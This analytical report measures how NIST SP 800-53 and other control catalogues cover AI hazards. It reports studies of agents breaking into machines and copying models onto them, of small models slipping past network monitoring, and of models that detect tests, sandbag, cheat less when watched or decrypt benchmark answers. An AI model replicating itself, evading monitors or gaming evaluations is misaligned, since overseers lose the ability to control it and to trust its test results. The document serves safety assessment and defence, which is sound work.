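The best-developed example comes from ordinary computer security, where the Center for Threat-Informed Defense, which MITRE runs, links SP 800-53 controls to the attack techniques in ATT&CK. It links AC-7, which limits failed logins, to password guessing, for instance. Its mapping of Revision 5 to ATT&CK version 8.2 has 4,191 links, nearly half of them from controls on access or configuration.

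*An investigation of security controls and MITRE ATT&CK techniques* (Rahman and Williams, 2022) analysed a later version of the mapping, with 188 techniques and 298 controls (not counting enhancements). Fifty-three of the techniques (28%) had no control that reached them. These techniques mostly help intruders get past defences or learn about the system they are attacking. Only 101 of the controls reached any technique.

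Rahman and Williams picked out 20 controls that together reach 134 techniques. All 101 controls reach 135, so the other 81 add only one technique, though they also provide backup when one of the 20 fails. If reaching a technique means doing enough to counter it, this is good evidence that one general control can handle many attacks.

Both alarming figures depend heavily on the mapping's rules. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 Mapping Scope* leaves out any control that only monitors, as well as nine of the 20 control families, including logging, incident response and staff training. The 197 controls without a link are therefore not useless. For example, an intruder might run an ordinary command to see who is logged in. Few companies can block that command, because administrators need it, but a log could reveal the intruder. A technique like this can count as uncovered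 even at a company that monitors for it.

The rules also leave out most of what intruders do before they get in, such as scanning a target or renting servers. Version 10 of ATT&CK, which Rahman and Williams used, had 17 techniques for these stages. If all 17 are among the 53 missed techniques, the controls miss 36 of the other 171, or 21% instead of 28%.

By contrast, the links themselves overstate coverage. Rahman and Williams point out that a link doesn't show whether a control stops a technique completely or is enough on its own. The Secure Controls Framework's *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM)* (2026), which builds on the same mapping, links 21 controls to credential dumping, in which an intruder copies login details from a computer's memory or files. One of the 21, an oversight function that reports to the organisation's executives, gets the same strength score as least privilege.

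### Do newer attacks escape older controls?

NIST finalised Revision 5 of SP 800-53 in September 2020, and MITRE released version 8 of ATT&CK the following month. A simple test of how well the controls anticipate new techniques would compare their coverage of techniques already in ATT&CK with their coverage of those added from version 8 onwards. Much lower coverage of the newer techniques would suggest that SP 800-53 anticipates poorly. No published study seems to have made this comparison, and the existing mapping between controls and techniques would give a misleading answer.

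Version 8 added techniques for attacking network equipment, as well as those for scanning targets and renting servers. The mapping's rules exclude nearly all of these, so the newer techniques would look badly covered regardless of what the controls could do.

An entry's date also doesn't reliably show how old the attack is. Intruders were scanning networks decades before MITRE added scanning to the main ATT&CK list in 2020, so it would be wrong to count scanning as a hazard that NIST had to foresee.

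A technique may also lack a control because nobody has looked for one yet. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2024) acknowledges that control mappings are "left behind" when ATT&CK changes. By December 2024, MITRE had added 107 techniques and modified 480 since version 9 (2021). The SP 800-53 mapping covered ATT&CK version 14.1, then about a year old. Bergeron and Robbins (2025), in *Get in Sync with ATT&CK and CTID*, describe an editing tool that flags every link whose technique has changed. The tool saves work on existing links, but someone still has to assess the new techniques from scratch.

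A fairer test would use only attacks that intruders first carried out after September 2020. The judges would get the 2020 text of the controls and, ideally, wouldn't know how old each attack was. SP 800-53 might do quite well, since 20 controls can reach so many techniques, but probably only if the judges were generous.

### What existing lists have for AI agents

*SentinelAgent* (Patil, 2026) maps 20 SP 800-53 controls to delegation, in which one AI agent hands part of a task to another. In this mapping, least privilege means that each subtask gets the minimum access it needs, and AC-5 (separation of duties) means that at least two agents must take part in a high-risk operation. The wording of existing controls can therefore apply to agents fairly easily. But the mapping can't show what SP 800-53 misses, because Patil started with controls relevant to delegation. Calculating a coverage figure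 would require starting with the hazards of delegation, including any that no control addresses.

Some of the 20 links are weak. Three controls, including SI-4 on system monitoring, depend on a check of whether a subtask still fits the user's original request. On its own, this check caught only 13% of attacks written in carefully reworded language. Patil also lists PM-25 as the insider threat control, but in SP 800-53 the insider threat programme is PM-12. PM-25 limits the use of personal information in testing, training and research. An organisation that loaded the mapping into its compliance software would check the wrong control.

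Patil's security system blocked all 150 attacks in a test that Patil also designed, using attack types chosen because the system could catch them. Patil acknowledges this and says that a test by outsiders would be stronger evidence. The paper also claims full coverage of nine of OWASP's ten risks for agents. However, it lists "Insufficient Logging" as the tenth risk instead of "Rogue Agents", which is the tenth in OWASP's published list, so its coverage claim leaves out the risk closest to an agent acting on its own initiative.

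*The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026) compares more lists in less detail. Auditors at Eticas, the AI auditing company where all three work, matched the company's list of risks against 18 laws, standards and other lists. For bias and fairness, 12 of the 18 had a close match. For agents, only five did. The EU AI Act and NIST's AI Risk Management Framework had weaker matches for agents, and the other 11 had no match.

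Galdon Clavell and colleagues blame gaps in coverage of agents on what amounts to the pacing problem, since companies adopted agents within about 18 months. They write that every framework that directly covers agents dates from 2025 or later. But their table shows a close match for AIR 2024, a list of 314 risks that researchers drew from government rules and company policies in 2024, so at least one earlier list seems to have covered part of the subject.

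A framework with no category for agents may still protect people from them. The EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems whether or not they are agents, and AC-6 can apply to agents without mentioning them. Counting categories favours new, specific lists over old, general ones. The Eticas comparison is therefore strong evidence that older frameworks contain little guidance written for agents, but much weaker evidence that their rules fail to cover agents.

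Sometimes a catalogue has a gap because nobody has developed a defence that it could usefully require. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, sorted 116 papers into a grid of 28 cells by the part of an agent they concern and how long an attack takes to unfold. Seven cells had no published defence, and three of those contained documented attacks. One of the seven covers attacks that come through outside tools and build up over several sessions.

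Chu sorted the papers alone and doesn't rule out being off by one paper in any cell, so some of the seven cells counted as empty may not be. The survey also leaves out most industry work, and companies may already use defences that they haven't described in a paper.

### Who gains from a gap

Many of those who found gaps in coverage also offer something to fill them. Patil built a security system for delegation, and Eticas sells audits. Cisco sells security products for AI, and the Cloud Security Alliance runs an assurance programme based on its own matrix of controls.

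The Cisco study is the least convincing. *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025) rated Cisco's framework and four alternatives on seven dimensions, such as supply chain and content safety. Cisco's framework got "Yes" on all seven, while the alternatives together got "Yes" on three of 28 ratings.

Several of the seven dimensions repeat the principles Cisco used to design its framework, so that framework was almost certain to score high. MITRE's ATLAS got a "No" for multi-agent systems and tools, although MITRE had added techniques for attacks through agents' tools three months earlier. None of the dimensions covers agents that do damage on their own initiative, so leaving that out could not lower a framework's score.

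The Cloud Security Alliance checked each of the 247 controls in its matrix for an equivalent in AIUC-1, the standard for AI agents. *AI Controls Matrix v1.1* (Bregkou, 2026) reports no gap for 70 controls, a partial gap for 73 and a full gap for 104. But 97 of the full gaps concern subjects such as physical security and staffing, which AIUC-1 deliberately leaves to other standards. AIUC-1 covers 28% of the matrix if only controls with no gap count as covered, and 58% if those with a partial gap count too. Excluding the 97 controls raises these figures to 47% and 95%.

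| Controls included | Only full matches count | Partial matches count too |
|---|---|---|
| All 247 | 28% | 58% |
| The 150 left after removing deliberate exclusions | 47% | 95% |

A competitor could quote 28% and AIUC could quote 95% from the same judgements. The bottom row is more useful for a company that already follows a general security standard. The seven remaining gaps include a control against prompt injection, in which an attacker slips instructions into what a model reads, and tests of how an organisation responds to AI incidents. Bregkou used the AIUC-1 version for the second quarter of 2026, and AIUC may have closed some of these gaps since.

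The Alliance also found full matches for only 7% of its controls in NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and generative AI profile. As Bregkou notes, NIST didn't write these as control catalogues, so a low figure is to be expected. All of the Alliance's comparisons start from its own matrix, so they can't show which controls the matrix itself lacks.

*Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (Huwyler, 2025) reports that its nine threat categories cover all 133 AI incidents in a sample from 2025, with 81 of them classed as misuse. This perfect score may reflect how broad the categories are, since almost any incident would fit one of them. Huwyler also published the list after the incidents had happened. Sorting the next year's incidents without changing the list would be a better test of whether it anticipates new incidents.

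Eticas has something to sell, but its finding can still be right, and it fits the revision histories, in which most entries written for agents date from 2025 or later. These studies would be much more persuasive if somebody without a stake chose the hazards, and if several people judged the links separately and published how often they agreed. Stelling and colleagues came closer to this in their study of company frameworks, where two more researchers checked every score.

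### Hazards that nobody listed

A coverage study can't count a hazard as a gap if the hazard is missing from its starting list. Galdon Clavell and colleagues tried to address this by reversing the comparison. They took the 12 risk areas in NIST's generative AI profile and looked for each one in the Eticas list. The list covered seven directly and four partially. It omitted the twelfth, intellectual property, except for leaks of confidential material.

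The reversed check takes little effort and is worth doing, but it can reveal a missing risk only if the second list includes that risk. NIST's 12 areas include neither autonomous replication nor evaluation awareness, so the check couldn't have shown whether the Eticas list lacks them.

A hazard that a coverage study would count as covered can remain a problem in practice. Galdon Clavell and colleagues found that seven of the 18 frameworks address leaks of personal data. They then graded an early version of GPT-4 using published results from tests that put people's email addresses in its input. The model disclosed none of the addresses when the testers simply asked, but it disclosed them in 51% of trials when given one example of a model giving an address away, and in 84% when given three.

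In an older study, *Compliance Cautions*, Stevens, Dykstra and colleagues (2020) asked what could still go wrong at an organisation that followed a security standard to the letter. Without using a list of hazards, they went through three US standards, on federal tax information, payment cards and the electricity grid, and found 148 problems. Experts at organisations that used the standards assessed 49 of these, confirmed 36 in their own workplaces and thought another ten could plausibly occur elsewhere.

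Nearly all the problems the experts assessed were plausible, and most were real. This kind of audit can find a control that fails even when everyone follows it, which a mapping can't. It still depends on what the auditors can imagine, and few people in 2020 would have asked whether the software might copy itself to another computer. But the publishers of AIUC-1 or the Cloud Security Alliance's matrix would probably learn more from a similar audit than from another comparison of lists. They would also need a way to receive the results. Stevens and colleagues found no clear process for reporting problems with the standards they had audited.

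## Experiments on autonomous replication and the controls that apply to it

Since 2023, researchers have split autonomous replication into steps and tested models on each one. That makes it a good subject for a small coverage study, because one can check which existing controls would hinder each step.

### From passwords to RepliBench

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models and was then called ARC Evals, published the first detailed test of autonomous replication in July 2023. OpenAI had briefly described a preliminary trial by the same group when it released GPT-4 that March. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato et al., 2023) examined how close AI agents were to making money, buying computing power with it, installing themselves on new machines, and trying something else when a plan failed. The researchers gave four agents 12 tasks that should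 all be easier than doing this in the real world. The tasks ranged from finding a password in a set of files to giving an existing model further training, and the agents completed only the easiest.

The definition doesn't require a model to steal its own weights. Kinniment and colleagues left this out so that the test would be useful even if somebody else had already leaked or stolen the weights.

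In 2025, the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, built a larger set of tests called RepliBench. Its 20 groups of tasks cover four abilities: obtaining money and computing power, obtaining model weights, installing a copy on a new machine, and keeping that copy running. One task is to pass the identity checks that financial companies require of new customers, and another is to buy computing time from a cloud provider.

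The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* tracks 11 of the 20 over time. The best model from early 2023 had a success rate below 5% on them, and by summer 2025 two models had passed 60%. Models were best at getting money and computing power, but they struggled to install copies of themselves and keep them running.

These scores can make models look more capable than they are. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 groups, but a task counted as passed if any of ten attempts succeeded. Under that rule, a model with a 7% chance per attempt would pass a task about half the time. Scores on separate steps are also a poor guide to performance on the whole job. If a model succeeds at each of four steps 60% of the time, and can't retry, it completes all four only 13% of the time (0.6<sup>4</sup>). The *International AI Safety Report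 2026* (2026), published in February, judged that current systems could not yet combine, over long periods and in real environments, the abilities needed for a loss of control.

### End-to-end tests in 2026

Three months later, Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley, published a test that combined several steps. An agent had to break into another computer, copy a model and the software to run it onto that computer, and start the copy. An attempt succeeded if the copy answered requests.

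In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, succeeded in copying an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) in 2 of 36 attempts (6%). Opus 4.6, released nine months later, succeeded in 29 of 36 (81%). The success rate for OpenAI's models rose from 0% for GPT-5 to 33% for GPT-5.4. None of these models copied itself, because the agents had no access to their own weights. A small open-weight model from the Qwen family did copy itself, in 33% of attempts. In a separate run, it spread from Canada through machines in the US, Finland and India in 2 hours 41 minutes after a single prompt.

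All these rates exclude attempts in which the model refused. GPT-5.4 refused 46 times out of 82, so its rate falls from 33% to 15% if refusals count as failures. The lower rate is the better figure for a customer using GPT-5.4 through OpenAI, but the higher one matters more for open-weight models, because people with the weights can cheaply remove a model's tendency to refuse.

The targets were also very easy, since each had one simple flaw and no other defences. Jamieson O'Reilly, a security specialist quoted in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, compares such environments to "soft jelly" and expects a company with even moderate monitoring to do much better.

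Anthropic studied much cheaper hardware, household devices such as off-brand TV boxes, in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026). Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could do many of the steps in self-replication but made mistakes when combining them. GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed the whole sequence in simplified tests. Saxton (2026) reports in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* that GLM-5.2 reached all eight simulated devices in four of five trials. The researchers call this result an upper bound because they had left a way into each device that needed no login.

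Anthropic also ran a 26-billion-parameter model across 15 real TV boxes, which cost about $55 each. The model produced 0.39 tokens a second, or roughly 1,000 words an hour. A model that slow would spread slowly, with the number of copies doubling over days, but switching off one data centre would not stop it. Zhou and Freeman expected small models to match GLM-5.2's result by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate.

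*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) looks oddly cautious compared with all this. The October review calls the evidence on autonomous replication "Speculative", but that rating rests on two studies that disagree, and the review covers models only up to mid-2025, so it leaves out the steepest part of the rise. Its criticism about realism is still a good one, since none of the 19 studies it reviewed, on replication and other abilities, was a strong guide to behaviour in real use. For the most dangerous abilities, such a study may never exist, because no responsible researcher would release a replicating model onto the internet as a test.

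### Do models replicate without being told to?

Palisade told its agents to replicate, so the success rates measure their ability to replicate, not their inclination to do so. The UK AI Security Institute had no evidence of models trying to replicate spontaneously.

Air and colleagues cite a 2025 study whose results seem to conflict with this. More than half of the models tested tried to copy themselves when they controlled a group of servers and were under pressure to keep a service running. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes similar scenarios. In one, the agent has to spread a heavy workload across machines, and in another, an automated process keeps shutting services down.

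Starting more copies is often the obvious way to do such a job, and ordinary cloud software does it routinely. I therefore treat these results as weak evidence that models want to survive, but as fairly good evidence that an agent with permission to start servers may start more copies of itself than anyone intended. Whether or not models want to survive, a limit on how many servers an agent may start would help.

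### The update lag

Anthropic included autonomous replication in its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, two months after METR's test. But by April 2025, the three leading developers had stopped treating it as a threshold. The increase from 6% to 81% came after that.

The first control text is harder to date. Under the EU code of practice of July 2025, signatories are to consider self-replication when they assess risks, and federal guidance from October 2026 includes a practice on copies of model weights. A lesser-known catalogue may have covered replication earlier. The starting date is also uncertain, because the models in METR's first test couldn't replicate. A later starting point is March 2025, when *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) reported working copies. A third option is Palisade's test, which combined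 copying with a break-in.

| Starting point | Months to the EU code | Months to the federal practice |
|---|---|---|
| First detailed test, July 2023 | 24 | 39 |
| Report of working copies, March 2025 | 4 | 19 |
| Break-in and copying combined, May 2026 | −10 | 5 |

The lag therefore ranges from below zero to more than three years, depending on the dates chosen. March 2025 seems the fairest starting date, because a test that models fail is a warning of a capability rather than a demonstration of it. Counting from then, the lag is either 4 or 19 months.

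Both figures understate the lag. Considering an ability in a risk assessment doesn't stop a model from copying itself, and the federal practice is nonbinding guidance. SP 800-53 still has no control written for replication, so the lag hasn't ended for its users if it is measured to the arrival of a binding safeguard of that kind.

### Which existing controls apply

The table lists the four abilities in RepliBench and the break-in from Palisade's test, with a rating of the SP 800-53 controls that apply to each. "Inside" means on the systems of an organisation that has properly implemented NIST's moderate baseline, which includes every control listed. "Outside" means everywhere else.

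| Step | Main controls | Inside | Outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get money and computing power | AC-5 (separation of duties), AC-6 (least privilege), IA-12 (identity checks) | Partial | Partial |
| Get the weights | AC-4 (information flow), AC-6, SC-7(5) (network traffic blocked unless approved) | Sufficient if the weights are secret | Missing if they are public |
| Break into another machine | RA-5 (finding flaws), SI-2 (fixing them), CM-7 (turning off unneeded functions) | Partial | Depends on the owner |
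| Install and start the copy | CM-7(5) (only approved software runs) | Partial | Missing |
| Keep the copy running | CM-8 (inventory), SI-4 (monitoring), IR-4 (incident handling) | Sufficient if the inventory is complete | Missing |

Apart from IA-12, all these controls were in Revision 4, which NIST published ten years before METR's test. That counts as anticipation.

**Money and computing power.** A company can deny an agent access to its cloud account or require a person to approve each purchase. But SP 800-53 has no control specifically for spending, and an agent might earn or steal money elsewhere. Banks and cloud providers would then have to stop it with their own payment and identity checks. These checks are probably the weakest barrier in the table, since models did best on this part of RepliBench.

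If a model's weights are secret, limits on reading them and sending them out should be enough. Monitoring is less dependable because it is more likely to catch the largest models than small ones. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, experts point out that moving hundreds of gigabytes across a monitored company network would look suspicious. However, Saxton ran a compressed model with 1 billion parameters that took up only 768 MB. At that ratio, the 27-billion-parameter Qwen model that copied itself across three continents would need about 20 GB, which is less than many companies back up every night. A rule that blocks unapproved addresses works for a file of any size.

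**Breaking in.** RA-5 and SI-2 are meant to remove flaws like those in Palisade's targets, and CM-7 should close entry points like those Anthropic left open in its simulated devices. The rating is only partial because strong models can also find previously unknown flaws, which SI-2 can't fix in advance.

If a model copies itself to an ordinary office computer, CM-7(5), which allows only approved software to run, should stop the unapproved copy from running at all. The control offers less protection on a server that the company already uses for AI, because the software for running models is already approved there. These servers also have the most suitable hardware for running the copy.

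**Staying in operation.** The company owns the machines, so it can switch them off once it finds the copy. The Cybersecurity Framework covers both steps, with outcomes for monitoring networks and removing the causes of incidents. Both steps depend on the inventory, because staff won't check a server they have forgotten about.

These ratings come from reading the controls, and the experiments can't confirm them because Palisade and Anthropic both weakened or left out the defences. Testing the controls directly would be more useful than more mappings like this one. Palisade has published its test code, so someone could rerun the test with the moderate baseline in place to see how far the 81% falls, then remove one control at a time to see which controls account for the drop.

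### People, malware and other people's computers

SP 800-53 often assumes that the threat is a person or a person's malware. SI-3, the control on malicious code, covers threats such as viruses and worms. A copied model may consist of the same files that the company uses every day and be started by an approved agent with a valid login, so a virus scanner would have nothing to detect. The personnel security family relies on background checks, signed agreements and sanctions, none of which is much use with a model.

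This assumption causes limited problems inside an organisation, because protection there comes mostly from technical controls. AC-6, the least-privilege control, has covered "processes" as well as users for years.

A much more serious problem is the assumption that whoever runs a system also controls where its copies end up. The Cybersecurity Framework's first outcome on inventories covers "hardware managed by the organization". IR-4 has the same practical limit, because a company's incident team can't unplug a TV box in a stranger's home. General controls written years earlier therefore cover much of this ability inside a well-run organisation but do little about copies already outside it.

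When a model's weights are public, an agent may not need to copy them from its own machine to replicate. In some of Palisade's successful runs, the agent worked out that the weights were publicly available and downloaded them to the target from Hugging Face. Controls on what leaves the first machine would not have prevented this, although the target's owner could have blocked the download.

The developer can't recall an open-weight model. Once people have the weights, they can run the model without the developer's monitoring, and a later fix reaches only those who choose to install it. The UK AI Security Institute estimates that open models lag closed ones by four to eight months. Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026, so on that estimate an open-weight model of similar ability was due between June and October.

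GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, fits that estimate fairly well, at least for hacking. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that it can build complete cyberattacks by itself, and that simple techniques bypassed its safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests. They work at Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu and has an interest in showing that its own safeguards are better. But even excellent safeguards would have been temporary, because anyone with the weights can remove them.

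A catalogue could help only before the developer publishes the weights. A control could require replication tests at that stage, but specifying what the developer should do after a bad result would be harder. Bengio and colleagues report that leaving dangerous material out of the training data shows some promise for preventing models from helping with weapons. This approach would be much harder to apply to replication, which involves renting servers, installing software and fixing whatever goes wrong, because people want AI agents to have those skills.

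## Experiments on evaluation awareness and the assessments it weakens

When a model fails a replication test, researchers usually conclude that it can't replicate, which assumes that it tried. A model that recognises the test could hold back, and one that recognises a test of its honesty could behave better than usual. Researchers have therefore started to measure how well models distinguish tests from real use, and whether recognising a test changes their behaviour.

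### Asking, counting and looking inside

The most direct method is to show a model a transcript and ask whether it comes from a test or from real use. Needham and colleagues did this in 2025 with nine leading models and 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources, as *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) describes. The best overall score was 0.83, which means the model rated a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation 83% of the time. Guessing would score 0.5. On transcripts of agents at work, the best score was 0.95.

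Li and colleagues tested 12 newer models on 746 transcripts, with scores between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each did better than their predecessors. The rise from 0.83 to 0.89 means little by itself, because the two studies used different transcripts and questions. Questions that work well on one model can do little better than guessing on another. Every model rated conversations written by Claude Opus 4.5 the most realistic, so a developer could change its model's score just by choosing different examples of real use.

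Another method is to count how often a model remarks, without prompting, that a scenario may be a test. Li and colleagues note that the rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20% to 80% during training. But the count depends on what a model tends to say out loud. *Evaluation Awareness*, an online summary of Anthropic's findings on Claude Mythos Preview, reports an increase of about 30% in such remarks over an earlier model. Anthropic attributed the increase mostly to more refusals and a new way of phrasing them.

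Researchers can also look for signs of recognition in the numbers a model computes internally. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found an internal difference between test prompts and real ones in all six open-weight models, though it may partly reflect exam style, since the real prompts were ordinary chats and the test prompts included school maths. At least 93.9% of each model's answers to test prompts contained no sign that it suspected a test, and the internal difference barely predicted which answers would show suspicion. An assessor who only counts such remarks could therefore miss most of the recognition.

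### Does the model act on it?

Recognising a test affects the result only if the model behaves differently because of it. To find out whether it does, researchers keep the task the same and strengthen or weaken the model's belief that it is being tested.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested Anthropic's models on a task with a tempting shortcut, sometimes adding a line that said the task was part of a benchmark. With the line, Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. An assessor who tolerated cheating in up to 10% of runs would therefore pass Fable 5.2 if the line was included and fail it otherwise. The result is tentative because it comes from a couple of days' work on a single task.

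Earlier studies mostly found small effects. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Sheshadri and colleagues, in which only five of 25 models had a gap of more than 1% in how often they complied with requests. It also cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that models' remarks about being in a test had little effect on their behaviour. Both findings could be compatible with the result for Fable 5.2, which is a newer model.

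Anthropic's own figures support the same conclusion but are hard to interpret. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines the figures for Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic gave one model access to internal signals and had it review transcripts of behavioural tests, then had a second model score them. In 43% of transcripts, Mythos 5.2 apparently treated the situation as a test and let that influence a real choice, compared with between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. As cheema points out, Anthropic gives little indication of whether the influence made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

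Evaluation awareness can bias test results in either direction. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes cases where the model privately took a scenario for a test and behaved well, and others where it decided the scenario was fake and did something it should have refused. Tests can therefore make a model look worse than it is, but the belief that a scenario is fake is dangerous when it is wrong, as it was in the incidents covered by Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Recognizing a test can also inflate ability scores. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports that the model worked out which test it was taking and decrypted the answers.

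Even experts with good access can disagree about why a model behaves better in tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute both found that newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but disagreed on whether the cause was improved training or awareness of the test. An ordinary auditor would have little chance of determining which it was.

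### Controls and thresholds that depend on valid tests

Several controls in SP 800-53 require testing. Tests of an AI agent give good evidence only if the agent behaves in them as it does in actual use.

| Control | What the organisation must do | Baselines |
|---|---|---|
| CA-2 | Assess whether its controls work | All three |
| SA-11 | Have developers test what they build | Moderate and high |
| CA-8 | Run penetration tests | High |
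| CM-4(1) | Analyse changes in a separate test environment first | High |
| SC-44 | Provide an isolated place to open suspicious files | None |

Evaluation awareness weakens tests of an agent's behaviour far more than tests of permissions or firewalls. If a penetration tester hides instructions in an email to see whether an agent obeys them, the agent may recognise the email as a test, so its response may not show how it would treat a real attack.

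SP 800-53 lets an organisation choose unannounced assessments under CA-2(2), which only the high baseline includes. These are a sensible precaution with staff, who may behave better when they expect an inspector, but they do little here because a model can recognise a test from its content. CA-7, on continuous monitoring, is more useful because it covers the system in operation, and it is in all three baselines.

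Capability thresholds depend even more heavily on tests. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 had reached its first threshold for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1, but not the second, CB-2. A high score is fairly good evidence that a model has an ability, as long as the model didn't find the answers somewhere. But a developer can go without further safeguards when scores are low, and a low score is weaker evidence that the model lacks the ability.

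Anthropic looked for signs that Mythos 5.1 was underperforming on purpose. A grader model read 800 transcripts and gave none of them more than 1 out of 10 for sandbagging. This makes crude sandbagging unlikely, but the audit could easily miss a model that held back without writing anything suspicious. The 500 transcripts on biology and chemistry also came from tests for CB-1, which the model had already reached, so they provide little evidence about whether it held back on CB-2.

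Evaluation awareness can also weaken outside assessments that rely on a developer's results. To assess Mythos 5.1's ability to do AI research, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, and added a few tests of its own. If the model had recognised some of those benchmarks as tests and held back, some of the scores METR relied on would have been too low.

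Safety cases vary in how much they depend on behaviour in tests. Stelling and colleagues list three common arguments: that a model can't cause the harm, that safeguards would stop it, or that it is unlikely to try. A model that recognises tests directly undermines the first and third. The argument from safeguards holds up better, especially if an assessor can check the safeguard without the model's cooperation, as with network isolation.

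A developer can also decide in advance what to do when a test is inconclusive. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 three leading developers strengthened their safeguards because their tests couldn't rule out that new models might help someone make biological weapons. Under that approach, a doubtful low score leads to more protection. Applying it to every ability takes a lot of resources, since no test rules out everything.

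Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model remarked on the test so often. An assessor of ordinary controls using NIST's procedures in SP 800-53A could similarly record "other than satisfied", a finding that also applies when there isn't enough information to decide. The procedures can therefore already handle a test that the assessor distrusts, but they include no guidance on when to distrust one.

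### Malware and diesel cars

Computer security had this problem long before language models. Analysts open suspicious files in an isolated environment to see what they do, and by the mid-2000s some malicious programs were checking for signs of such an environment and doing nothing harmful if they found any. In 2013, NIST added SC-44, which requires an environment for opening such files, but the control statement doesn't require it to resemble an ordinary computer. Analysts made their environments more realistic anyway, ran files on physical machines, and relied more on monitoring programs on computers in normal use.

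The Volkswagen case shows the risk of a regulator depending on one kind of test. Volkswagen's software identified the laboratory procedure from clues such as the position of the steering wheel. It went undetected in the US for about six years, until researchers at West Virginia University tested the cars on ordinary roads with portable equipment. One car emitted up to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides.

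Both the US and the EU had already banned devices that defeat emissions controls, so the problem wasn't a missing rule. US regulators had caught truck engine makers using similar software in 1998. The regulators later required on-road tests for trucks but kept testing cars mainly in laboratories.

Rules on testing then changed at different speeds. The US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen on 18 September 2015. A week later, it told carmakers that it might test any car under driving conditions outside the standard procedure, which it already had the power to do. The EU had been working on a road test since 2011. Its road-test limits became binding for new types of car in September 2017 and for all new cars two years later. At first, they allowed cars to emit 2.1 times the laboratory limit.

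Catalogue keepers could learn especially from the American response. An assessor with general authority to vary the test can react within days, without waiting for a new procedure to be published. But a road test works because it measures cars in real use, and tests of a model's most dangerous behaviour have to stay partly artificial.

### Rules that mention the problem

SP 800-53 has no control for systems that recognise when they are being tested. Some newer documents address the problem or come close, including Claude's constitution, which Anthropic uses in training and which describes how its models should behave.

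| Document | Operative words | What an auditor could check |
|---|---|---|
| NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (2023) | "conditions similar to deployment setting(s)" | How the test setting differs from real use |
| EU code of practice (2025) | "minimise the risk of model deception during model evaluations" | Which methods the developer used |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (2025) | "significantly diverges from performance under real conditions" | Little, because this defines a research topic |
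| California's SB 53 (2025) | "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" | Whether the developer reported an incident it knew about |
| Claude's constitution (2026) | "Behaving consistently, whether or not you think you’re being tested" | Behaviour with and without signs of a test |

The NIST wording comes closest to anticipating evaluation awareness. NIST published it more than a year before Anthropic reported that Claude 3 Opus had questioned in a response whether it was being tested. An auditor can compare a test environment with real use and ask for changes, but a model may still recognise a test that looks realistic to the auditor.

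The EU code addresses the problem most directly, and came out only two months after Needham and colleagues' paper. It gives sandbagging as its example of deception and expects developers to use methods that are at least state of the art. An auditor could ask which methods a developer used and why it rejected others. It would be much harder to establish whether the methods worked, because the paperwork would look the same for a model that deceived everyone as for an honest one.

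SB 53 requires a developer to report a model that uses deception to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, if the deception greatly increases the risk of catastrophe and doesn't happen in a test designed to provoke it. This requirement applies after the deception has occurred, and the law doesn't help an auditor discover such a model.

An auditor could easily check whether a model meets the test-recognition criterion in OpenAI's governance framework, since Li and colleagues measured the same ability. GPT-5.4 scored 0.83, so it probably meets the criterion, though this might not have any consequences while the tiers are mostly exploratory.

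### Is this just a measurement problem?

Catalogues arguably don't need a new control for evaluation awareness. CA-2 already requires organisations to assess their controls, and if the assessments are misleading, researchers should build better ones. The diesel case supports this argument, since regulators changed the test and kept the ban. A control forbidding models to recognise tests would also be a bad one. Heidari and colleagues found the internal difference between tests and real use even in models not yet trained as assistants, so it may be hard to remove.

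Measurement is also improving somewhat. Li and colleagues argue that developers should publish awareness scores next to safety results, and have released tools for doing so. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026), OpenAI says its newer models can often recognise tests, and the company also monitors models during training and internal use.

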